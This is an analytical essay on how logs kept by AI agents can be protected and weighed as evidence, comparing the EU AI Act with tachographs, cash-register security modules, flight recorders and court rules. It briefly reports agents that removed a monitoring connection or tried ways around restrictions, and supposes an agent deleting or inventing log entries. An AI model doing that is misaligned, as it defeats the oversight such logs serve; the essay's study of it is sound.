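Independent logging may not matter much for private use, since the AI Act does not treat private users as deployers and they have little reason to deceive themselves with false logs. It is harder to arrange when a recruiter at a haulage company runs a screening agent for work on a personal laptop. The company would have to route the agent's email and model requests through its own servers, and block the agent from company data if it connected any other way.

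### Replaying the run

An investigator with enough recorded detail can run the software again and see whether it does the same thing. In 2010, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, described a way to do this even when the machine's owner may be dishonest:

1. The software runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that logs every message in and out. It also logs events that could differ between runs, such as the exact moment of a timer signal.
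2. With each outgoing message, the machine sends a signed hash of its log so far, and the recipient keeps it.
3. The auditor obtains the log and checks it against those hashes.
4. The auditor then feeds the recorded inputs and events to a trusted copy of the software and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

The auditor does not have to trust the program that kept the log. If the owner edits the recorded messages, the messages no longer match the hashes that other people hold. If the owner has altered the software instead, the trusted copy will not produce the same outputs.

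Haeberlen and colleagues tried this method on Counterstrike, an online shooting game whose players often cheat with modified software. The method detected all 26 cheats they had downloaded, without any information about how they worked. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and each player's log grew by about 148 MB an hour after compression. To save time, an auditor can replay only some segments of a run, but may then miss faults in the others.

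The recruitment agent's harness is ordinary software, so this method should work well on it. An auditor could treat the model's replies as recorded inputs, replay the morning of the rejection, and check whether a correct harness would have written the same entries and sent the same emails. If the harness had secretly added a sentence to the rejection, the replayed email would not match the one it sent.

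Checking the model is more difficult. The auditor would need the random choices made during the run and screener-3.2 itself, but the AI Act's retention rules cover logs and documentation, not old versions of the software. Even with both, tiny differences in how processors do arithmetic can change which word a language model produces. An auditor could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest supplier might then swap in a similar, cheaper model undetected. Comparing the replies with a supplier's stored copies, as in *Hearsay*, avoids the arithmetic problem. It shows that the harness received the reply the supplier has on file, but not that the supplier ran the model it had promised.

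An exact replay of applicant 4417's scoring would reproduce the score of 41 and the sentence about payroll software, whether or not that sentence was true. An investigator could still use the recorded inputs to test the stated reason by changing the application and scoring it again.

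## How do other fields record machines and operators they do not trust?

The haulage company's lorries already carry recorders that lawmakers designed on the assumption that drivers and employers might falsify the data. EU law limits how long a driver may drive without a break, and a late delivery gives both the driver and the company a reason to exceed the limit. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) therefore requires a tachograph, which records the lorry's speed, distance and position, and the driver's identity and activities. The data must be "accurate and reliable", and the equipment must guarantee their integrity and origin. The AI Act's provisions on logs contain no such requirement.

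### Tampering with a tachograph

A tachograph has two main parts. The motion sensor, typically mounted on the gearbox, sends pulses as the lorry moves, and the vehicle unit in the cab converts them into speed and distance. A driver who wants an hour's driving to look like rest has to stop the pulses or keep them from reaching the unit. The technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) cover the obvious methods:

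- If the driver cuts the power to the sensor or the unit for more than 200 milliseconds, the unit records a power interruption.
- If the driver interrupts the data between them, or feeds in data that fail an authentication check, the unit records a motion data error.
- If the driver holds a magnet to the sensor, the sensor must either be immune to it or react so that the unit records a fault.

The driver could also replace the sensor. To make this detectable, an approved workshop pairs the original sensor with the unit, which copies the sensor's identification data into its memory. At the roadside, an officer can display the serial number of the sensor currently connected.

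A second source of motion data guards against tampering methods that nobody listed. The unit compares the sensor's pulses with movement calculated from satellite positions. If the sensor indicates that a lorry is parked while the satellite data show it moving at 80 km/h, the unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". Other independent sources were optional until a 2021 amendment made one compulsory. A recital in EU tachograph legislation links the idea to a Joint Research Centre report on attacks. After that report from the Commission's science service, lawmakers wanted both independent corroboration of the motion data and protection against magnets.

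A driver could exploit a gap in the comparison. Under the 2016 wording, the unit records no conflict during a ferry or train crossing, since the lorry moves without its wheels turning. But the driver declares the crossing by hand, and an officer who suspected a false declaration would have to check it against the recorded positions or a ferry ticket.

### Seals, workshops and roadside checks

An approved workshop seals the tachograph and its vulnerable connections, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox, because electronic checks would achieve little if the driver could open the equipment. The workshop puts its own mark on each seal. Only approved workshops and trained control officers may break a seal, except when somebody has to repair or modify the lorry. In that case, a written statement of when and why the seal was broken must stay on board, and a workshop must replace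 the seal within seven days. Workshops also inspect every tachograph at least every two years for broken seals and traces of manipulation devices.

This system gives a lot of power to workshops, which depend on haulage companies for business. The European Union's tachograph regulation requires member states to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage companies. National authorities must audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. The card a workshop needs to calibrate tachographs is valid for at most a year. An outside company that kept a log for the recruitment agent would have a similar conflict of interest if the haulage company paid it, and Article 12 does not provide for anyone to audit that company.

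Officers can also query newer tachographs by radio while the lorry is moving. Every 60 seconds, the unit prepares an encrypted and signed summary that includes the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption and any motion conflict. The summary helps the officer decide which lorries to stop. It can never lead to an automatic fine, and the authority must delete it within three hours unless it indicates possible manipulation.

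The ban on automatic fines makes sense because a tachograph cannot establish intent. The regulation defines an "event" as an abnormal operation that "may result from a fraud attempt", and a "fault" as one that may result from a malfunction. Either a loose cable or a dishonest driver could cause a power interruption. The same approach would suit an agent's log, where an unexplained gap is a good reason to investigate but does not show that the agent removed anything.

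The regulation also prohibits the haulage company from giving drivers any direct or indirect incentive that could encourage misuse, and it normally makes the company liable for its drivers' infringements. A comparable rule for AI would prohibit a provider from rewarding an agent during training for what appears in its log.

### What the driver still writes

Despite these precautions, the driver still supplies part of the record. The unit automatically registers driving when the lorry moves and work when it stops, but the driver can change the work entry to rest. A driver who spends an hour unloading pallets can therefore record it as rest, and data from the sensor and satellite receiver won't show that the entry is false.

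The driver's identity is uncertain too. A personal smart card identifies the driver, and authorities check a shared electronic register so that nobody obtains two cards. This check does not stop a driver from borrowing a colleague's card. The motion data would then be accurate, but the record would attribute the driving to the colleague.

These entries resemble the recruitment model's stated reason for a score. The recorder stores them as entered, but whether they are true depends on the person or system that supplied them. An inspector would need a record from elsewhere, such as the warehouse's delivery note, to disprove the claimed hour of rest.

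### Numbered sales in German cash registers

Cash registers present a similar problem, because a restaurant's owner controls the machine that records its taxable income. Deleting a few sales by hand would leave mismatched totals and gaps in the numbering. Sales-suppression software, often called a "zapper", removes selected sales and adjusts the remaining records so that the log looks complete to a tax inspector.

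Germany responded with section 146a of its Fiscal Code and an ordinance of 2017, the Kassensicherungsverordnung or KassenSichV, which have applied since 2020. An electronic register must work with a technical security device that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has certified. The device contains a security module, a storage medium and a standard interface through which inspectors can obtain the data. It handles a sale as follows:

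1. The register tells the module that a transaction has begun, and the module sets the start time and the next transaction number.
2. The register supplies the details of the sale and the method of payment.
3. When the transaction ends, the module sets the end time and calculates a check value, which is a digital signature over the record.

Suppose a café records ten sales, which the module numbers from 101 to 110. If the owner deletes sale 104, the numbers have a gap. If the owner instead changes its amount from €40 to €4, the check value no longer matches. Renumbering the later sales to close the gap would invalidate their check values too, and the owner cannot calculate new ones because the signing key is inside the module. A harness that keeps its signing key in an ordinary file lacks this protection.

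The module cannot number a sale that the owner never enters. The ordinance partly addresses this through the receipt that the owner must give the customer. It carries the transaction number and check value, so the customer holds some evidence that the owner cannot change. Tax officials can also arrive unannounced, buy a coffee and look for the sale in the exported data. But if the owner takes cash, gives no receipt and leaves the register untouched, the signed record shows no sign of the missing sale. When the rules took effect, German law did not require a business to have an electronic register, so the owner could use an open cash box instead.

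The German design therefore protects strongly against later deletion but less strongly against omission, because the register controls which sales reach the module. The harness similarly controls which events reach its log, and Zhao proved that an agent's own signed log has the same limitation.

### How much fraud gets past these recorders?

Reliable figures for the remaining fraud are scarce, partly because of how inspectors look for it. Roadside officers choose many lorries because their tachographs have transmitted something suspicious, so manipulated equipment is probably more common among these lorries than among all lorries on the road. But these checks miss any device that causes no suspicious entry, so the number of detected cases could understate the amount of fraud.

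Stopping lorries at random and having a workshop examine each one thoroughly would give a better estimate. Tax authorities can check cash register records by comparing declared sales with something the owner finds harder to hide, such as how many coffee beans a café bought. This may reveal missing income, but it usually cannot identify the missing sales.

The tachograph rules suggest that lawmakers expect some attacks to succeed. Manufacturers must test their equipment for vulnerabilities at least every two years, and a certification body must confirm that people with publicly available knowledge cannot exploit known weaknesses. This test is useful, but it leaves out weaknesses that only a determined specialist would find. Member states must also ban the production and sale of manipulation devices, which suggests that there is a market for them.

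### Flight recorders

Flight recorders protect evidence mainly against destruction. On an airliner, they record cockpit sound and flight data such as altitude and control positions. The usual design standard requires the casing around the memory to survive a severe impact and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. A beacon helps searchers find the recorder under water.

After a crash in the EU, Regulation 996/2010 gives an independent national safety authority immediate control of the flight recorders and their contents, so the airline does not choose which recordings to hand over. The authority investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the law restricts other uses of cockpit recordings. METR had much less access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI selected and supplied the records.

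Flight recorders still fail in ways that matter for AI logs. They need electricity, and both recorders on Jeju Air Flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed in South Korea in December 2024. US rules require newer airliners to have a separate power source that keeps the voice recorder running for about ten minutes after the main supply fails.

Routine overwriting can also destroy evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight in January 2024, the US National Transportation Safety Board obtained no cockpit sound from the accident because the recorder kept only the latest two hours and nobody switched it off in time after landing. The EU now requires recorders on large new aircraft to keep 25 hours. The recruitment agent's log entries may be deleted after six months, so the equivalent of switching off the recorder would be to suspend deletion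 as soon as applicant 4417 complains.

A crew can interrupt the record too. Both recorders on SilkAir Flight 185 stopped before the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 1997. US investigators believed someone had deliberately disconnected the voice recorder, but the official Indonesian investigation could not determine why the recorders had stopped. Their strong casings could not preserve the missing minutes, which had never been recorded.

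### EU rules for ordinary computer logs

Some EU cybersecurity rules protect logs much more explicitly than Article 12 of the AI Act does, without requiring special hardware. Banks and other financial companies must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 12 of its technical standards, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, requires them to take measures against "tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access" for log data in storage and in transit. They must also be able to detect logging failures and must synchronise their clocks with a reliable source.

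DORA could therefore require a bank that uses an AI agent to assess loan applications to protect the agent's log, while the AI Act requires only that the log exist. How far this duty extends is debatable, because DORA's logging rules are safeguards against intrusions and data misuse. They cover events such as access, system changes and network traffic, but not the reasons for refusing a loan. The agent's log would probably still count as a record of system activity.

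The second set of rules, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 (European Commission, 2024), applies the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive to digital businesses such as cloud providers and social networks. These businesses must back up their logs, review them regularly, and protect them from "unauthorised access or changes". Where appropriate, the logs must also show when somebody started, stopped or paused logging, and what administrators did.

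The regulation does require the business, under point 3.2.6 of its annex, to monitor the availability of its monitoring and logging systems "independent of the systems they are monitoring". Such monitoring might have helped in OpenAI's October incident, where an agent removed a program's connection to a monitoring system. But availability means only that the logging system is working, so a harness that runs all day and leaves out every second rejection would pass this check.

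The NIS2 rules protect logs from "unauthorised" changes. If an AI agent altered a log, a company might argue that the change was authorised because it had given the agent permission to write to the folder containing the log. A bank would find that argument harder to make, because DORA's standards list tampering and deletion separately from unauthorised access.

Neither of these regulations covers the haulage company. But the NIS2 rules may apply to the recruitment agent's provider if it is large enough and hosts the agent as a cloud service. The protection of applicant 4417's log entries could then depend on whether the company had bought a hosted service or installed the same agent on its own machines.

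### The regimes beside Article 12

The table compares the rules for each kind of recorder. In the second column, "threat" means the person or problem that the rules mainly guard against.

| Regime | Threat | Who writes the record | Second source | Who certifies the recorder | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU tachograph | Driver and haulage company | Sealed unit, with manual entries by the driver | Satellite data and another independent motion source | Recognised certification body for security; national authority for the approved type | Company and control officers |
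| German cash register | Owner of the business | Register supplies the sale; security module adds time, number and check value | Customer's receipt | BSI | Tax inspectors |
| Flight recorder | Crash, fire and loss of power | Separate recorders fed by sensors and microphones | Partial overlap between sound and flight data; air traffic control records | Aviation authority | Independent safety authority |
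| DORA standards | Intruders and misuse of data | The financial company's systems | None specified for the content of entries | No certification in the logging article | The company and its supervisors |
| NIS2 regulation | Security incidents, including unauthorised changes | The business's systems | Independent monitoring of whether logging is available, but not of what it records | No certification in the logging provisions | The business and its supervisors |
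| AI Act, Article 12 | None specified | Usually the AI system's own software | None required | For recruitment, the provider assesses its own product | Provider, deployer and, on request, authorities |

The last row shows how much Article 12 leaves to the provider. DORA and NIS2 are the fairest comparison, since they also cover many kinds of software and don't prescribe a particular recorder. Their short provisions on tampering and failed logging show that a general rule can require protection without specifying the technology. Article 12's broad scope is therefore a good reason not to require an equivalent of the tachograph's seal, but a weaker reason to impose no duty to protect the log.

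### An "ethical black box" for robots

Well before the AI Act, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously record its sensor data and internal state. They argued that investigators could use the record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, which would help establish who was responsible. They also argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a recorder.

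The proposal works best for physical robots. Suppose a care robot knocks somebody over. A recording from its distance sensor could show whether it detected the person, and the commands to its motors could show whether it tried to stop. Investigators can compare both with the robot's position and the person's injuries.

The internal data are harder to use. A separate recorder can store the robot's decision to continue, but the robot's own software has to supply that decision. If that software is a language model, its explanation may be as unreliable as the recruitment agent's stated reason.

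### Where the comparison fails

The recorders in lorries and cash registers capture a few things that legislators chose in advance. The tachograph regulation requires only seven categories of data, including speed, driver activity, and events and faults, most of which are determined by the rules on driving time. Nobody can write an equally short list for an agent that uses general software tools. Even a rejection can be an email, a changed status on a website or a name deleted from a shared spreadsheet.

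Physical quantities are also easier to check against a second source. A lorry cannot normally drive from Lyon to Milan without turning its wheels and changing its position, so a wheel sensor and a satellite receiver can measure the same journey independently. No comparable second source exists for the reason behind a score. Changing an application and scoring it again is an experiment after the event, so it doesn't provide a second record of what happened at 09:14.

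Certification would also be difficult for a provider that replaces its agent's language model several times a year. A tachograph manufacturer must notify the approving authority before changing the device's software or hardware, and the authority may ask for new certificates. This is practical for a device that does the same job for years, but the provider could hardly wait for a full examination each time it replaced the model. It could more easily have the recorder certified separately and leave that part alone when the model changes, much as a haulage company can change drivers without replacing the tachograph.

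Drivers and restaurant owners adapt too, so an agent's ability to adapt does not by itself make the comparison useless. Drivers used magnets and restaurant owners used zappers to falsify their records, and the authorities responded with new technical rules. But those responses took years, whereas the agents in OpenAI's July test tried many ways around their restrictions within days. A rule that lists known tampering methods would probably go out of date much faster for agents.

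The older designs transfer best to the narrow parts of an agent's work. The haulage company's mail server could give each rejection its own number and a signature over the exact text, as German cash registers do for each sale. The email to applicant 4417 could carry both, as a receipt does, so the applicant could later prove what the company had sent. The signature would not show that the sentence about payroll software was true, just as a signed record would not show that the driver had really rested for an hour.

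## How much weight can an authority or court give to an AI system's log?

The AI Act will require the recruitment agent to be able to keep a log, but it has no provision on how far a court should believe one. If applicant 4417 sues, the court first decides whether it may consider the log (admissibility), then how much weight to give it. If a fact is still uncertain, the party with the burden of proving it loses on that fact. A missing entry can therefore hurt either side, depending on which one had to prove the fact it would have recorded.

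### The English presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales start by assuming that a computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, wrote that courts would presume "mechanical instruments" were in order at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Commission counted computers among these instruments.

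The earlier rule was almost the reverse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

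The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the record must prove that it worked. According to Computer Weekly, courts apply the same presumption in civil cases, so it could also affect a rejected job applicant in England.

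A rebuttable presumption is difficult to challenge because the evidence needed to rebut it is usually inside the system, which the person disputing the record often cannot inspect.

### What the Horizon records showed

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to cover any losses for which the Post Office held them responsible. If Horizon showed more cash than the till contained, the Post Office could demand the difference and prosecute the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. The Post Office secured over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

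Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. The High Court's 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office* describes a fault from 2015 in which a subpostmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash and the screen appeared to freeze. Each further press of the Enter key recorded another £8,000, so the accounts showed four deliveries instead of one and a shortfall of £24,000. Nobody had altered an entry afterwards, so a hash chain would not have detected the error.

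The judgment also found that staff at Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of the system, an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that remote changes were possible. Fujitsu's logs of this privileged access were little help, because until July 2015 they recorded when users logged on and off but not what they did.

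The truth came out slowly, and mostly from outside the system. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* says that the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office later hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, then dismissed them in 2015. It spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters in court. In the *Bates* litigation, former Fujitsu staff gave evidence about remote access, and the subpostmasters' expert examined Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

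Sources disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. Solicitors Journal puts more blame on the law. It reports that the Post Office had argued for repealing section 69, and cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who says the Law Commission wrongly believed that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them.

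Both explanations are plausible, because each problem made the other worse. The presumption meant the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon worked, and because it didn't disclose known faults, defendants had little evidence to rebut the presumption. The same could happen to applicant 4417 if the provider knew that its harness sometimes dropped entries and didn't tell anyone.

### Reform in England by late 2026

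Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection tools, and to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

An agent's log would be hard to classify on this basis. The model generates the score of 41, but the harness arguably only captures it. If a reform exempted "captured" entries, the presumption could still apply to most of the log, including any entry the harness recorded incorrectly. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because the uncertain outputs of AI models now appear in evidence.

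Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a milder rule, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments.

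Ministers had objected in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could cause serious delays. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records her reply that evidence so common should not be "above the law". In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and observed that criminal courts there still functioned. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a fault could make their case without proper access to the system.

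After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot believed that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft amendments on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not amend the rules' hearsay part.

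The Bill became law without either amendment, so the presumption survives. New procedure rules could make it easier to challenge but probably could not abolish it. The committee took the view in its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law.

### What EU law presumes about electronic records

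The EU has no general code of evidence, and most member states let judges assess evidence freely. Section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, for example, requires a court to decide according to its own conviction after considering everything in the case, and to give reasons. A German court could therefore believe the recruitment log's delivery entry but not the reason the log records for the score.

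The main exceptions for electronic records are in the EU's eIDAS Regulation, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2024/1183. eIDAS attaches presumptions to "qualified" services, whose suppliers must meet set requirements and submit to official supervision. An ordinary timestamp or signature is still admissible but carries no presumption.

| Qualified service | What the court presumes | What it would still have to decide about the recruitment log |
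|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (Article 41) | The date and time are accurate, and the data bound to them are unchanged | Whether the event happened at the time the entry gives, or earlier or later |
| Electronic seal (Article 35) | The data are unchanged and came from the organisation that sealed them | Whether the sealed statement is true |
| Electronic ledger (Article 45k) | The records are unchanged and in a unique, accurate chronological order | Whether every event reached the ledger |

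These presumptions cover what cryptography can support. If the harness wrote a false reason and obtained a qualified timestamp for it one second later, at 09:14:10, the court would presume that the reason existed at that time and had not changed since. In the ledger presumption, "accurate" describes the order of the records, not their contents.

### The 2019 proposal to penalise missing logs

In November 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability for new technologies proposed a much stronger rule, called "logging by design". Producers would have to equip a technology to record its operation if that information was typically essential for establishing whether one of the technology's risks had materialised. The duty would also depend on the cost of logging, the danger posed by the technology and the effects of logging on other people's rights.

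As a sanction, the group also proposed that if the information was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the fact that the information should have proved. Suppose a delivery robot injures somebody, and the victim has to prove that the robot's distance sensor failed. If the robot kept no sensor log, the court would presume that the sensor had failed unless the defendant proved otherwise. An operator who had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from the producer that had left out the logging function.

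The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The disclosure rule resembles Article 12 of the AI Act, but Article 12 has no such presumption. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A narrower version of the sanction survives in the Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the product was defective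 in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage suffered;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

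The directive's recitals cite a product without a legally required logging function as an example of a breached safety requirement. A provider that ignored Article 12 could therefore face a presumption of defect, though this is unlikely before the logging duty begins in December 2027. If the provider's harness only failed to record a single event, neither of the first two presumptions clearly applies, because the product has a logging function and the provider has no record of the event to disclose. The 2019 proposal would have covered that case.

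### Machine records in American courts

US federal courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Because the rule applies to statements by people, a time that a server recorded automatically is generally not hearsay, and the party offering it mainly has to show that the process produces an accurate result. Since 2017, a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying.

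In *Machine Testimony* (2017), law professor Andrea Roth argued that a machine's output can mislead in ways comparable to a human witness's testimony. People can be insincere, ambiguous or mistaken, and courts test them with oaths and cross-examination. A machine's output can mislead because its designer built it to give false results, because the output is unclear, or because the machine's analysis is faulty. Since nobody can cross-examine a machine, Roth proposed other safeguards, such as access to the software before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs and, in some cases, a requirement for corroboration.

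Her approach suits an agent's log because it does not depend on whether the machine has intentions. Applicant 4417's lawyers could learn much more by submitting altered versions of the application to screener-3.2 and looking at the scores than by questioning a witness who only certified that the harness had copied the reason correctly.

A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would deal with part of the problem. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet the rules on expert testimony. The court could admit the evidence only if it would help decide the case and was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that the system had applied reliably. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

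The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. On that timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the judiciary's committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approved it and Congress did not intervene. Even then, much of an event log would fall outside it. The time an email left a server, for example, is not an expert opinion, so an employer could still present that entry in the usual way.

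### When the maker holds the data

*Benavides v. Tesla*, which a Florida jury decided in August 2025, shows how much a case can depend on finding a record. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

According to The Washington Post's reporting on the trial, the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the data. Years later, the plaintiffs' expert recovered traces from the car's computer showing the upload, and Tesla then located the package on its servers. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car's software had detected before the crash. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it.

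The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jurors also heard evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing, so one cannot tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced them.

The plaintiffs could contradict Tesla only because they had access to the damaged car. Applicant 4417 has no comparable machine to examine. If the provider hosts the recruitment agent, both the log and the machine that produced it are on the provider's premises, and a search for deleted data would need the provider's cooperation or a court order.

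### Applicant 4417 sues

Suppose applicant 4417 is 58 and sues the haulage company in an EU country for age discrimination. The rejection email said that the company wanted someone at the start of their career. The company produces a log signed by the provider. It has entries for the reading of the application, the rejection email and its delivery, but entry 2, with the score and the reason, is missing.

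The Product Liability Directive would not help the applicant, because it covers injury and damage to property or data, and its recitals exclude claims based only on discrimination or financial loss. A breach of Article 12 would not by itself entitle the applicant to compensation under the AI Act either.

The EU's Employment Equality Directive, 2000/78/EC, is much more useful. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, Article 10 requires the employer to prove that there was none. The sentence about someone at the start of their career may well be enough. The company then needs an innocent explanation for the rejection, and it would expect to find one in the missing entry, so the gap hurts the company even without a special rule about logs.

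If the email had been neutral, the applicant would be in a weaker position. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else. But it added that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. The haulage company produced three entries, so it has not refused everything. The applicant could also request their personal data in the log under Article 15 of the GDPR, but the company cannot supply entries that no longer exist.

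If the provider signed the log with a qualified electronic seal, the court presumes that the three entries came from the provider and have not changed. With an ordinary signature, the company may need an expert to establish this. Neither would explain why entry 2 is missing, because the harness could have failed to write it, or somebody could have removed it before the provider signed the log.

An English court might start by presuming that the harness worked properly. The missing entry is some evidence that it didn't, so the company would probably have to prove that the rest of the log was reliable. In a US federal court, the result would depend on why the entry is missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.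 The rule applies only to information that the party should have preserved for litigation, so it would not cover an entry that the harness never wrote.

A data protection authority may need less proof than the applicant does, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it processes personal data lawfully and fairly. The authority could therefore hold the missing record against the company even if nobody knew why it was missing. To fine the provider under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority would have to establish a breach, and one lost entry among 2,400 is weak evidence that the agent lacked a logging function.

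### Should a gap count against whoever kept the log?

The main argument for such a rule is that the haulage company and the provider control the logging. They choose the harness, decide where to store the log and can test it every day, whereas the applicant can do none of this. If a gap had no consequences for them, they would benefit more from a log that lost embarrassing entries than from a complete one.

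In some situations, German law already counts missing records against the party responsible for them. Under section 444 of the Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to keep it from an opponent, the court may treat the opponent's claims about its contents as proved. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, if a doctor fails to record an essential treatment step in the patient's file, even unintentionally, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it.

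But honest companies lose entries too. SWE-agent dropped refused replies without anyone interfering, and OpenAI erased evidence by repairing its own software. The company that suffers from a missing entry may also not be at fault, since a deployer usually cannot inspect the provider's harness. The 2019 expert group recognised this problem when it gave operators a claim against the producer.

A strict rule could also make logs worse. A company that records every stage of a recruiter's review has more places where an entry might be missing than one that records only the final email, so companies might record less. The rule would penalise visible gaps more than false entries. A manager who noticed a missing approval before trial would have a reason to invent one, and a provider that rewarded its agent for complete logs might teach it to invent entries too.

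Requiring intent, as US Rule 37(e) does, protects honest companies but works poorly when an AI agent deletes evidence. If the recruitment agent deleted entry 2 on its own initiative, the haulage company would not have intended to deprive anyone of evidence. The applicant would still have lost the entry, and the company would have benefited from what its own agent did.

The German medical rule is a better model because it presumes only that the unrecorded step was not taken. If the company's procedure requires a recruiter to approve each rejection and the log contains no approval for applicant 4417, a court could presume that nobody approved that rejection. The company could rebut this with the access system's record of the recruiter opening the application and confirming the decision. If the company says an outage destroyed that morning's entries, an alarm from a separate machine would support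 that explanation.

This approach works less well for the missing score. The absence of a reason does not show whether the agent relied on age, an employment gap or payroll experience, so it gives a court no grounds to presume the applicant's theory over the others. The equality directive's rule is safer here because it first requires some evidence pointing to discrimination, such as the sentence in the email.
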